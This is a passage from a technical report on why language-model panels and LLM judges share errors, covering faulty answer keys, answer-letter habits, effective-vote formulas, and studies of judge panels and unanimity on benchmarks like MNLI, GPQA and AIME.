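The direction of the errors is better evidence, because all three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

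### Faulty answer keys

When the answer key is wrong, two models that give the same correct answer appear to share an error. This can seriously distort measurements of how often models agree when both are wrong, especially for accurate models.

The table shows what happens when two models make independent errors on four-option questions and 5% of the answers in the key are wrong.

| True accuracy of both models | Agreement when both are wrong, correct key | Same measure, 5% of the key wrong |
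|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 37% |
| 95% | 33% | 91% |

The two accurate models have no shared tendency to err, yet they seem to give the same wrong answer in nine out of ten cases where both are marked wrong. Faulty answer keys can therefore produce results that look like the finding that better models make more similar mistakes.

Audits have found faulty test questions where agreement is highest. Bradley found seven questions on which at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same answer and it differed from the key. In six of them, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a question from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, whose key lists B although all four models in the study answer D. In these cases, near-unanimous disagreement with the key was a good way to find mistakes in the test.

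However, errors in the answer key cannot explain most of the overlap in the older data. Bradley's median pair of models shared about 4,600 errors on a test of some 12,000 questions. If 5% of the test's answers were wrong, they would account for about 600 of those errors.

The contribution of faulty answer keys to the capability trend is harder to estimate. Goel and colleagues grouped questions by how few models answered them correctly, and questions with a wrong key should fall mostly into the hardest group. Similarity was nearly constant across the groups and rose only slightly in the hardest, which suggests a small effect. But that comparison averages over weak and strong models, and faulty keys matter most for the strong ones. Bradley, Goel and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues (in the Hugging Face part of their study) all used MMLU-Pro questions, so a fault in that test could affect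 all three results.

### Hard questions and tempting options

Models may also err together because a question is difficult or ambiguous, or because one wrong option looks right. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked independently but still made mistakes on the same hard parts of their task. To attribute models' shared errors to shared training, a study has to show more overlap than the questions alone would produce.

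Comparing models with random choice doesn't account for how strongly a single wrong option can attract a model. Bradley gave GPT-4o nine three-option questions about passages of text, without the passages, and repeated each question 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three questions, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. On one of these, it still preferred that answer when he removed the question and left only the options.

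Tieman and Markou use a stricter baseline, built from other models' wrong answers. If two models match more often than this baseline predicts, the appeal of a particular wrong option cannot fully explain their agreement. But the correction can be too strong, because if all the models learned the same misconception from the same websites, the baseline will count the effect of that shared training as a property of the question.

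A tempting wrong option damages a panel's vote as much as a shared gap in knowledge does, but the remedies differ. If two models make the same mistakes because of how they learned, replacing one may help. If the question misleads almost any reader, it will probably mislead the replacement too, and the developer would do better to rewrite the question or supply the missing information. A faulty answer key makes the panel look worse in testing than it is, but doesn't damage the vote.

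### Habits with answer letters

A model that does not know the answer to a multiple-choice question may favour a particular letter. Two models that favour the same letter will then give many of the same wrong answers, even if they share no mistaken beliefs.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had 24 models from ten families answer 500 multiple-choice questions four times, with the correct answer at a different letter each time. Ali recorded whether each answer was right or wrong, calculated which questions tended to be answered correctly or incorrectly together across the models, and separated these correlations into patterns ranked by strength.

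The strongest pattern was overall skill, with better models getting more questions right. The second strongest followed the letter of the correct answer. When a question's correct answer moved from B to C, the models' results on it became similar to their results on other questions with the answer at C, and bore little resemblance to their earlier results on the same question. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, accounted for much of this second pattern. It answered A 81% of the time when the options were in their original order. Removing it lowered the pattern's strength from 49.9 to 35.0 on Ali's scale, while removing any other single model left it between 47.1 and 52.4.

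Ali then gave a model credit for a question only if it answered correctly with the correct option in each of the four positions. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference has at most a 1 in 256 chance of passing this test on a given question. The remaining structure was barely distinguishable from what differences in skill would produce. It disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each group of close relatives, such as Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini.

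These results do not contradict those of Kim and colleagues. Ali's records show only whether answers were right or wrong, not whether two models chose the same wrong option. The test can also miss weaker patterns. In simulations with a second skill half as strong as the first, it detected the second skill only about a fifth of the time. Ali's work does rule out treating a cluster of joint failures as proof of missing knowledge before checking for letter habits.

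A habit of picking certain answer letters is also unlikely to explain most shared errors. In Bradley's experiment, GPT-4o's choices depended much more on an option's content than on its position. Models also share errors on questions without answer options. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* reports such errors in rough numerical estimates. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave models competition-style mathematics problems that call for a written answer. On 53% of the problems that several models got wrong, the models converged on the same wrong answer.

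### Agreement about random strings

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tried to remove the effect of knowledge on agreement. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told several models to choose A, B, C or D in response to each string. No choice was correct, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance would predict, with Cohen's kappa as high as 0.35.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the models share built-in tendencies that are separate from any facts they have learned. A constant preference for one letter cannot by itself produce this result, because kappa subtracts the agreement expected from each model's usual letter frequencies. Something in the strings must have led the models toward the same choices.

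The explanation could simply be that the models tend to copy a letter they have just seen. If the strings draw evenly on the 95 printable characters of a standard English keyboard, about three-quarters of them contain at least one capital A, B, C or D, so models with this tendency would agree quite often. Repeating the experiment with strings that omit those letters would test this explanation.

The experiment shows that models can agree even when they have no relevant knowledge, but not that the same tendencies cause their shared errors on real questions. The highest value may overstate the agreement between unrelated models, since four of the five models in the study come from two families.

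### What could make models err alike

Apart from letter habits, there are four main candidates:

- Overlapping training text. Developers collect much of the same public writing, including its popular misconceptions.
- Distillation. A developer trains one model on another's output, and the new model learns some of the mistakes along with the correct answers.
- Similar post-training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. They may use similar examples and reward similar answers.
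- Architecture. Most language models are transformers, a network design that relates each piece of text to the pieces before it.

The strongest evidence on architecture comes from Goel and colleagues, who compared transformers with Mamba, a design that processes text differently. They compared two versions of Falcon3, one of each design, with transformers from the Llama and Mistral families. The CAPA scores below are for models of about the same size.

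| Pair | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama or Mistral | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama or Mistral | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |

Before instruction training, sharing a family mattered more for similarity than sharing an architecture. Afterwards, transformers from different families resembled each other more than the two Falcon3 models did. Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than data and fine-tuning, but the last column is some evidence that it still has an effect. The comparison includes only one Mamba family, which is too few to be sure.

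Every type of model pair became more similar after instruction training. Across the 130 models, similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-trained models than among the others. This suggests that post-training is a cause, but instruction-trained models also answer test questions differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of similar training examples.

Kim and colleagues' result for shared architecture is harder to interpret because many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are adapted from existing models. Two models with the same base architecture may therefore also share most of their original training, so the result does not show how much of the 7.6 points is due to architecture and how much to training.

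There is less direct evidence about overlapping training text, largely because developers of commercial models rarely disclose their data. Spiro found that human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT's release had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases across five subject areas. This fits the idea that models absorbed people's misjudgements from their writing, but a correlation over five points is very uncertain.

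Distillation is also hard to identify from answers alone. It could explain the agreement between a pair like text-unicorn and Palmyra, but so could a common base model. Goel and colleagues excluded pairs from the same developer partly to avoid this problem, but that doesn't exclude cases where one company trains on another's output.

The evidence can distinguish agreement that comes from models' habits of choosing certain answer letters from agreement that comes from a question's content, and it shows that models can agree without sharing facts. It does not yet show how much of the remaining overlap comes from training text, distillation or post-training. To find out, researchers would need to train sets of models that differ in only one respect, which is expensive for models of useful size.

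### Checking the agents' lineage

A designer does not need to know the exact cause before removing obvious duplication from a panel. If the pharmacy buys its five agents from five vendors, it should find out what they have in common before treating them as separate advisers.

- Which base model does each product use? Different vendors may sell adaptations of one model. The contract should require a vendor to name the base model and announce any change to it, since a panel can lose variety through an update.
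- Are any of the models close relatives? Ali's results suggest treating successive releases, and fine-tuned versions of the same model, as near-duplicates until tests show otherwise.
- Did a developer train one model on another's output, or use the same instruction data for both? If the vendor won't say, the pharmacy should not assume that the models learned separately.
- What do the agents share when they run? Common prompts, worked examples and retrieved documents can all create agreement. In Ali's experiments, repeated answers from one model showed no detectable link between questions until the questions in a run shared a random seed (the number that starts the sampler's sequence of random choices) or a set of worked examples.

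Lineage helps predict shared errors, but imperfectly. Tieman and Markou found that models whose production processes seemed more different failed together less often. In the study of rough estimates, however, models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. Bradley found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct made unusually distinctive errors, while its successor, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, did not.

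The pharmacy should therefore also test the agents on questions like those its customers ask, varying the order of any answer options. A pharmacist should read the questions on which several agents give the same wrong answer and decide whether the fault lies with the agents, the wording or the answer key. If the agents still share many real errors, adding another language model may not help much. Gradient Institute also recommends using different methods, such as human review and rule-based checks. For the warfarin question, software could look up the two drugs in a maintained table of interactions, which would not depend on what any of the models had learned.

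## Counting the independent votes in a panel

If the pharmacy's five agents share many errors, the developer will want to know how many separate opinions they amount to. Pollsters face the same problem when they interview neighbours, who tend to give similar answers, so they learn less from ten interviews on one street than from ten across the country. Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling gives a formula for the size of an independent sample that would be equally informative. For a panel of agents, the formula gives the number of effective votes, which is the number of independent voters whose average would vary as much as the panel's.

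### From correlation to effective votes

Each agent's record has a 1 for every question it gets wrong and a 0 for every question it gets right. The average of k agents' records on a question is the share of the panel that gets it wrong. Suppose every agent has the same error rate e, so each record has variance v = e(1 − e), and every pair of records has the same correlation ρ, measured by phi.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the k variances, each equal to v, and the k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρv. Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k²:

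variance of the average = [kv + k(k − 1)ρv] / k² = v × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

The average of n independent agents has variance v/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of effective votes:

n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula the same way for several lines of reasoning. A panel of k agents has k effective votes when the correlation ρ between them is 0, and one when it is 1. Five agents with a correlation of 0.4 have 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.4) ≈ 1.9 effective votes.

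Adding agents helps less and less. The formula equals 1 / [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]. As the panel grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but the first stays the same, so the number of effective votes never exceeds 1/ρ.

| Correlation | 3 agents | 5 agents | 9 agents | 21 agents | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 21.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
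| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

When agents' errors are correlated, most of the panel is wrong on some questions and hardly any agents are wrong on others. Adding agents averages out their individual errors but not the errors they share.

The ceiling also applies to repeated samples from one model. The model at the start of this report is right 85% of the time on four-fifths of questions and 10% of the time on the rest. Across all the questions, the errors of two of its samples have a correlation of 0.43, so no number of samples is worth more than 2.3 independent votes. Real models can do worse. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings, depending on the model. For the model with the most correlated ratings,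 going from ten ratings to twenty raised the figure from 1.116 to 1.123.

### Nine judges, 1,000 items

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model acted as a judge, deciding whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The main test used 1,000 pairs from MNLI, a standard collection. For a version called ChaosNLI, 100 people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

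The correlation between two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.391, so the nine judges had 2.18 effective votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Five judges chosen at random had 1.96 on average, so the other four added only about 0.22.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. The average judge scored about 67.5%, so voting helped about as much as using the best judge alone. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was correct 90.9% of the time. If nine judges of this accuracy were independent, a unanimous answer would be wrong about once in 5,000 cases, but here it was wrong about once in eleven. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one judge disagreed.

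Kohli tried several ways to make the judges less alike. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature left the number of independent votes between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered it to 1.93, which fits the earlier finding that accurate models share more of their errors. Each of the three most correlated pairs contained judges from two different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini.

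Some judges made the panel's vote less accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and five other removals also raised it slightly. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges brought accuracy only to 72.2%.

### The simulated independent panel

A count of 2.18 doesn't tell a developer how much accuracy the correlation costs. To estimate that, Kohli simulated a panel with the same judges but independent errors:

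1. Sort the items into three equal groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, as a measure of difficulty.
2. For each judge and each group, record how often the judge gives each label when a given label is correct.
3. For each item, draw a label for every judge at random from these frequencies, separately from the other judges, and take the majority vote.
4. Repeat the draws 10,000 times per item and calculate how often the majority is right.

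The simulated panel was correct about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real one. Kohli repeated the exercise on two other ChaosNLI sets, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and on RewardBench. SNLI uses the same three labels as MNLI. In AlphaNLI, judges choose which of two explanations fits a pair of observations, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two chatbot responses.

| Test | Effective votes | Real panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
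|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge clearly beat the panel on three of the four tests, but a developer needs labelled questions to find out which judge is best.

Kohli also used a permutation test to check whether the correlation could be due to chance. Kohli shuffled each judge's record of right and wrong answers among items of similar difficulty, which preserved every judge's error rate in each group but broke any connection between judges on particular items. Over 10,000 shuffles, the correlation averaged 0.06 and never came close to the observed 0.391.

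This rules out chance as the explanation, but not difficulty. Both the simulation and the shuffling measure difficulty by human disagreement, and a question that people find easy can still mislead language models. Within each group, the simulation also treats all items with the same correct label as equally hard for a given judge. When Kohli used ten groups instead of three, the share of the MNLI gap that difficulty explained rose from 6.8% to 13.5%, and measuring difficulty for models would presumably explain more. The 22 points are therefore how much the vote loses to correlated errors, whatever their cause, and do not measure the effect of shared training.

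Some of the errors are also debatable. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and 36 of those came from the third of test items that people disagreed on most. On average, 35% of the annotators had chosen the label that the panel preferred. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges still had only 2.67 effective votes.

Human annotators' votes were not fully independent either. Kohli drew ten human labels per item at random, and they amounted to 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. Scaled down to nine people, these figures become 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9, roughly twice the models' counts. The labels were drawn independently for each item, so the shortfall comes entirely from people disagreeing or erring more on some items than on others. Developers therefore shouldn't expect nine effective votes from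 nine models.

### Why the count depends on the target

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested a larger panel on the same three ChaosNLI tasks. The 32 models came from ten companies and included newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. With each answer scored as right or wrong, the panel had about two effective votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges had. The formula implies average correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for Kohli's judges. The larger panel has up to five models from one company, which may account for part of the difference.

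The same answers gave higher counts when Li and colleagues compared them with the full spread of human labels.

| What the count measures | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors against the most common human label | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Closeness to the shares of human labels | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Variety in how judges depart from those shares | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The first row discards information. If 60% of people choose the first label, 30% the second and 10% the third, a judge that picks the second label makes the same error as one that picks the third, even though three times as many people chose the second.

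For the second row, Li and colleagues asked how many randomly chosen people would come as close to the human shares as the panel does. In this example, suppose 90% of the panel picks the first label and 10% the second. The squared differences from the human shares total 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. For m randomly chosen people, the expected total is (1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²)/m = 0.54/m. The two totals are equal at m ≈ 3.9, so the panel does as well as about four people on this item. A unanimous vote for the first label would give a total of 0.26 and match only about two people, so unanimity lowers a panel's score on this target when people are divided.

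The third row gives the number of different ways the judges depart from the human shares. It uses nearly the same formula as the previous count, but squares each correlation-like score between two judges before averaging. A score of 0.4 becomes 0.16, which raises the result for 32 judges from 2.4 to 5.4. Squaring also removes the sign, so the count does not reflect whether the judges' departures cancel out. Li and colleagues construct two panels of four judges for questions on which people are evenly split. One panel consists of two pairs of identical judges. In the other, the two judges in each pair always contradict each other, so the panel splits evenly. Both panels have the same count, but only the second reproduces the human shares.

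A developer has to choose the target before quoting a number. The pharmacy needs one correct answer about warfarin, so it should use the first row. A company that wants to estimate what share of readers will find a comment offensive should use the second.

### Swapping two members

Li and colleagues also looked for better small panels within their pool of 32. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and considered every panel they could form by replacing one or two of them. Of the panels that were more accurate than the original, they chose the one with the most variety, using the measure in the third row of the table. They did this for the three ChaosNLI tasks and for a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity.

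In all eight cases, variety rose by 25–56% and accuracy by 0.1–1.1 percentage points. The replaced judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements ranked between fifteenth and last. In the five-judge panel on SNLI, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which ranked 30th and 32nd, replaced Qwen3.8-max and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judge in the pool. The panel's accuracy rose from 86.85% to 87.1%. Replacing a strong judge with a weaker one can improve a vote if the strong judge repeats the others' mistakes and the weaker one is right on questions that they miss.

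The accuracy gains were one to eleven questions in 1,000, and Li and colleagues measured them on the same questions they had used to choose the panels. With thousands of candidates to choose from, some will score slightly higher by luck. The gain in variety is much larger, so it is safer to conclude that a developer can get a more varied panel with little or no loss of accuracy. It would be better to choose the panel on one set of questions and test it on another.

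### A panel that beat its best judge

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, got a better result from a panel with barely more effective votes. They used language-model judges at Amazon to check labels on 12,726 synthetic product listings in four languages. A judge reads a listing and decides whether it supports a claim such as "colour: silver", contradicts it or leaves it open. They ran seven models with three prompts each, for a total of 21 configurations.

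The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 configurations together had about 2.6 effective votes. The panel's majority was still right about 95% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration and 88.0% for the average one.

In the study by Scarinci and colleagues, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. The gap is much wider than in Kohli's study, where the figures were about 0.44 and 0.39, but Kohli used "family" for different models from the same company, while Scarinci and colleagues used it for one model under different prompts. With the correlations of 0.53 and 0.34, the formula gives 1.5 effective votes for one model with three prompts and 1.8 for three models with one prompt each. Accuracy was also higher with three models, at 91.8% compared with 89.9% for three prompts.

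Scarinci and colleagues made the answer key in a way that favours the panel. They accepted the listing generator's label without human review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, which settled 88.9% of the key. On those listings the panel is always scored as correct, and a judge that correctly disagrees with it loses a point. From an expert audit of 400 such cases, they estimated that about 2% of all the accepted and reviewed labels were still wrong. To match the panel's score, the best judge would have to be right on roughly three-quarters of the mislabelled listings, if it agreed with the panel on the rest. That is unlikely for a judge whose errors resemble the panel's, so the panel's lead is probably real but smaller than three points.

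Kohli's panel had nearly as many effective votes on AlphaNLI, 2.48, but scored 2.5 points lower than its best judge. The number of effective votes alone therefore can't predict whether a panel will beat its best member. It compares the panel with independent voters of average quality, and a panel's combined vote can be much better than the average judge but still worse than an exceptional one.

### Limits of the formula

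Like every measure of shared errors, the formula needs labelled questions. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) uses only the votes, without labels. Across packages, the number of "yes" votes from its five models had 3.1 times the variance expected from independent votes, which implies a correlation of 0.52 and 1.6 effective votes. But this method would count five perfect models as a single vote, because they would always agree.

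Correlations between raw scores have the same weakness, because judges' scores also correlate when all the judges correctly tell good responses from bad ones. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) had 13 judges rate chatbot responses and found average score correlations of 0.49 on two benchmarks and 0.71 on a third. Taken at face value, these would cap a panel at about 2.0 and 1.4 votes. When they instead recorded whether each judge's score was close to the reference score, the correlation on the third benchmark fell to between 0.45 and 0.53. On that measure, three judges are worth about 1.5 votes.

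Labelling enough questions is manageable, since the estimate settled after 200 to 300 questions in Kohli's data. But the estimate applies only to similar questions and the same set of judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports average correlations between 0.13 and 0.28 for 68 sets of judges, well below Kohli's.

The formula also assumes that all pairs of agents are about equally correlated and have similar error rates. Suppose a panel has five copies of one model and a sixth, independent agent. The average correlation is 0.67, which gives 1.4 effective votes. But the five copies always outvote the sixth agent, so the majority counts as only one vote. Removing the duplicates would leave two. Kohli checked for this problem with a second estimate that doesn't assume equal correlations. It divides the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, which measures how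 far the errors follow a single common pattern. The result was 2.16, almost the same as the formula's 2.18, so the assumption had little effect there. When the two estimates differ, the developer should look at the individual pairs.

Effective votes are most useful for judging the precision of an average. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* estimates that its ten judges are worth 3.5 independent ones. If all ten compare 100 pairs of responses, they cast 1,000 votes, and a statistical test that treats these votes as independent overstates the certainty of the result. In one of the paper's comparisons, correcting for this changed the conclusion.

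The paper also counts a unanimous vote of ten as evidence from 3.5 independent judges. The formula doesn't support this, because it describes how the panel's average varies over many questions, not what a particular set of votes implies. Suppose two panels of three agents answer yes/no questions. In both, each agent is right 70% of the time and every pair has an error correlation of 0.4, so both have 1.7 effective votes.

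| | Panel P | Panel Q |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 57.4% | 44.8% |
| Two right, one wrong | 0% | 37.8% |
| One right, two wrong | 37.8% | 0% |
| All three wrong | 4.8% | 17.4% |
| Majority is right | 57.4% | 82.6% |
| Unanimous answer is right | 92.3% | 72.0% |

Both panels are unanimous on 62.2% of questions. Q has the better majority vote, but P's unanimous answers are much more reliable. The panels differ only in how often all three agents fail together, which can't be determined from the correlations between pairs. To find out how far to trust a unanimous answer, a developer has to count how many of the unanimous answers on a labelled test are right, as Kohli did with the 319.

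## When agreement predicts a correct answer

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, estimates how often a whole panel fails together by combining the correlations between pairs of panel members with an assumption about how difficulty varies from question to question. The resulting formula calculates the probability that a panel's answer is right from three averages, all measurable on a labelled test.

### Liu's model

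The three averages are the agents' mean accuracy a, the mean correlation ρ between their errors, and s, the probability that a wrong agent gives the particular wrong answer that other wrong agents also tend to give. Liu calls that answer the attractor. The model generates the votes on each question in three steps:

1. Draw the question's difficulty, expressed as the probability p that any one agent answers it correctly. Over all questions, p averages a.
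2. Let each agent be right with probability p, separately from the others.
3. Let each wrong agent give the attractor with probability s. Otherwise it gives a wrong answer that no other agent gives.

In this model, errors are correlated only because all the agents face the same difficulty. If p were the same on every question, the correlation would be 0. If p were close to 1 on some questions and close to 0 on the rest, the correlation would be close to 1. Liu draws p from a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and sets its spread so that the correlation equals the measured ρ. This gives Beta(aκ, (1 − a)κ), with κ = 1/ρ − 1.

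The shared-error floor is the probability that every agent on a panel of M gives the same wrong answer. In the model it is:

floor = s^M × ∏ [(1 − a)κ + j] / (κ + j), with j running from 0 to M − 1

The product is the probability that all M agents are wrong, and s^M is the probability that, if they are, they all give the attractor. Liu calls it a floor because nobody who sees only the votes can detect these errors.

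Assuming a beta distribution can substantially affect the estimate. For both panels P and Q in the previous section, Liu's formula gives a 12.2% probability that all three agents fail together, but the true figures were 4.8% for P and 17.4% for Q.

### Five agents at 70% accuracy

Take the five agents from the start of this report, each right on 70% of questions, but now with an error correlation of 0.4. Then κ = 1/0.4 − 1 = 1.5 and (1 − a)κ = 0.45, so the probability that all five are wrong is:

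(0.45/1.5) × (1.45/2.5) × (2.45/3.5) × (3.45/4.5) × (4.45/5.5)
= 0.30 × 0.58 × 0.70 × 0.767 × 0.809 = 0.0756

Each factor is the probability that the next agent is wrong, given that all the previous agents were wrong. The first agent is wrong 30% of the time. But if four agents have failed, the question is probably hard, and the fifth is wrong 81% of the time. If the agents' errors were independent, all five would be wrong on only 0.24% of questions, about thirty times less often than they actually are.

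For the probability that all five are right, aκ = 1.05 replaces 0.45:

0.70 × 0.82 × 0.871 × 0.90 × 0.918 = 0.413

A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so s = 1 and the floor is the full 7.6%. The panel is unanimous on 41.3% + 7.6% = 48.9% of questions, and its unanimous answers are right 41.3/48.9 = 84.5% of the time.

Now suppose the questions have many possible wrong answers and s = 0.5. Five wrong agents all give the attractor with probability 0.5⁵ = 1/32, so the floor drops to 0.24%. The panel is unanimous on 41.6% of questions and right on 99.4% of those.

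| Five agents, each right 70% of the time | Unanimous | Unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, yes/no questions | 17.1% | 98.6% |
| Correlation 0.4, yes/no questions | 48.9% | 84.5% |
| Correlation 0.4, s = 0.5 | 41.6% | 99.4% |

On yes/no questions, correlation makes unanimity almost three times as common and much less reliable. Unanimity is stronger evidence when a question has many possible wrong answers and the agents' mistakes are spread among them. "May this patient take ibuprofen?" has only one wrong answer, so five mistaken agents must agree. They are less likely to agree if the pharmacy asks each of them which painkiller to give and at what dose. But if a question has ten options and one of the wrong ones is very tempting, unanimity is little better evidence than on a yes/no question.

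A developer can estimate s from how often two agents agree when both are wrong. In the model, two wrong agents match only if both give the attractor, which happens with probability s², so s is the square root of that rate. Kim and colleagues found an average rate of 42.3% on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which gives s = 0.65. With that value, the example panel's unanimous answers are right 97.9% of the time.

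That estimate is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that s is the same for every question. If s = 0.5 throughout, two wrong agents match 25% of the time, but they would match just as often if all wrong agents gave the same answer on a quarter of the questions and never matched on the rest. The floor would then be 0.0756/4 = 1.9%, and unanimous answers would be right only 95.6% of the time, which is more than seven times the error rate with s = 0.5 throughout. Common misconceptions probably produce a pattern closer to this second case, with agents all making the same mistake on a few questions.

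### Liu's experiments

Liu tested a panel of four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) on seven benchmarks. Five are mathematical, including two years of the AIME, an American competition for strong school students in which the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The other two are GPQA and MMLU-Pro.

In the first experiment, Qwen wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and Liu compared two ways of choosing among them. Self-consistency took the most frequent answer. Cross-model selection had the other three models solve the problem themselves, then took the candidate answer that most of them supported. The last column shows how often at least one of the 12 solutions was right, which is the best any selection method could do.

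| Test | Problems | Self-consistency | Cross-model selection | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME-2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| GPQA | 198 | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

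Cross-model selection scored higher on every test, but the largest gain in percentage points is only six problems out of 30. Liu reports a p-value of 0.001 for this gain, calculated by resampling the problems. A sign test gives weaker evidence, since cross-model selection won on six problems and lost on none, which would happen by chance one time in 64. The AIME-2025 gain is two problems, and it disappears in an appendix that lists the same panel at 33.3%. The GPQA gain is five questions and not statistically significant. OlympiadBench provides the best evidence, with a gain of seven points on 674 problems.

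Some of these gains may come from the other three models being better than Qwen at certain tasks. To isolate the effect of variety, Liu compared repeated samples from each of the four models with the same number of answers from different models, so that the average accuracy of individual answers was equal. The mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate on AIME-2024, but the difference was close to zero on AIME-2025 and GPQA (−0.8 to 3.6 points). Errors were less correlated between models from different developers (0.47) than between samples from one model (0.68), but the clearest evidence that this raises accuracy comes from AIME-2024, which has only 30 problems.

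On AIME-2024, agreement among repeated samples from one model predicted correct answers better than agreement across models did, even though panels of different models were right more often.

### Unanimous answers and the shared-error floor

In a second experiment the four models answered directly, and Liu took the most common answer. The table compares the panel's accuracy with the formula's prediction and shows how reliable its unanimous answers were.

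| Test | Panel accuracy | Predicted accuracy | Shared-error floor | Unanimous | Unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 97.5% | 1.4% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 95.9% | 0.4% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 75.9% | 4.0% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| AIME-2024 | 70.0% | 75.6% | 0% | 33.3% | 100% |
| AIME-2025 | 43.3% | 53.1% | 0% | 20.0% | 100% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 38.1% | 3.0% | 13.1% | 76.9% |
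| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 46.1% | 14.3% | 48.0% | 70.2% |

A low floor does not guarantee reliable unanimous answers. On GPQA, the whole panel gave the same wrong answer on only six of 198 questions, but it was unanimous on only 26, so almost a quarter of its unanimous answers were wrong. The perfect AIME scores are based on 16 unanimous answers in total. A panel whose unanimous answers were wrong 17% of the time would still get 16 in a row right about once in 20 attempts.

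Liu's measurements suggest that the floor on MATH-500 is low mainly because the models are good at those problems. The formula implies that all four models fail together on about 2% of MATH-500 problems and about half of GPQA questions. Liu attributes the low floors in mathematics to scattered wrong answers, but wrong answers are more concentrated on MATH-500, where the leading one accounts for 78% of the mistakes, than on GPQA, where it accounts for 49%.

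Liu also tried the idea on code, where two programs count as agreeing if they produce the same outputs on a set of test inputs. The four models' programs all agreed on 147 of 164 problems, and 95.2% of those solutions passed separate tests. On the other 17 problems, 52.9% passed.

### How well the formula predicts

The predictions of panel accuracy were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. They come from a refined version of the formula that replaces s with separate probabilities for up to six wrong answers. With a single s, the predicted floor on MMLU-Pro was 41.1%, nearly three times the measured floor.

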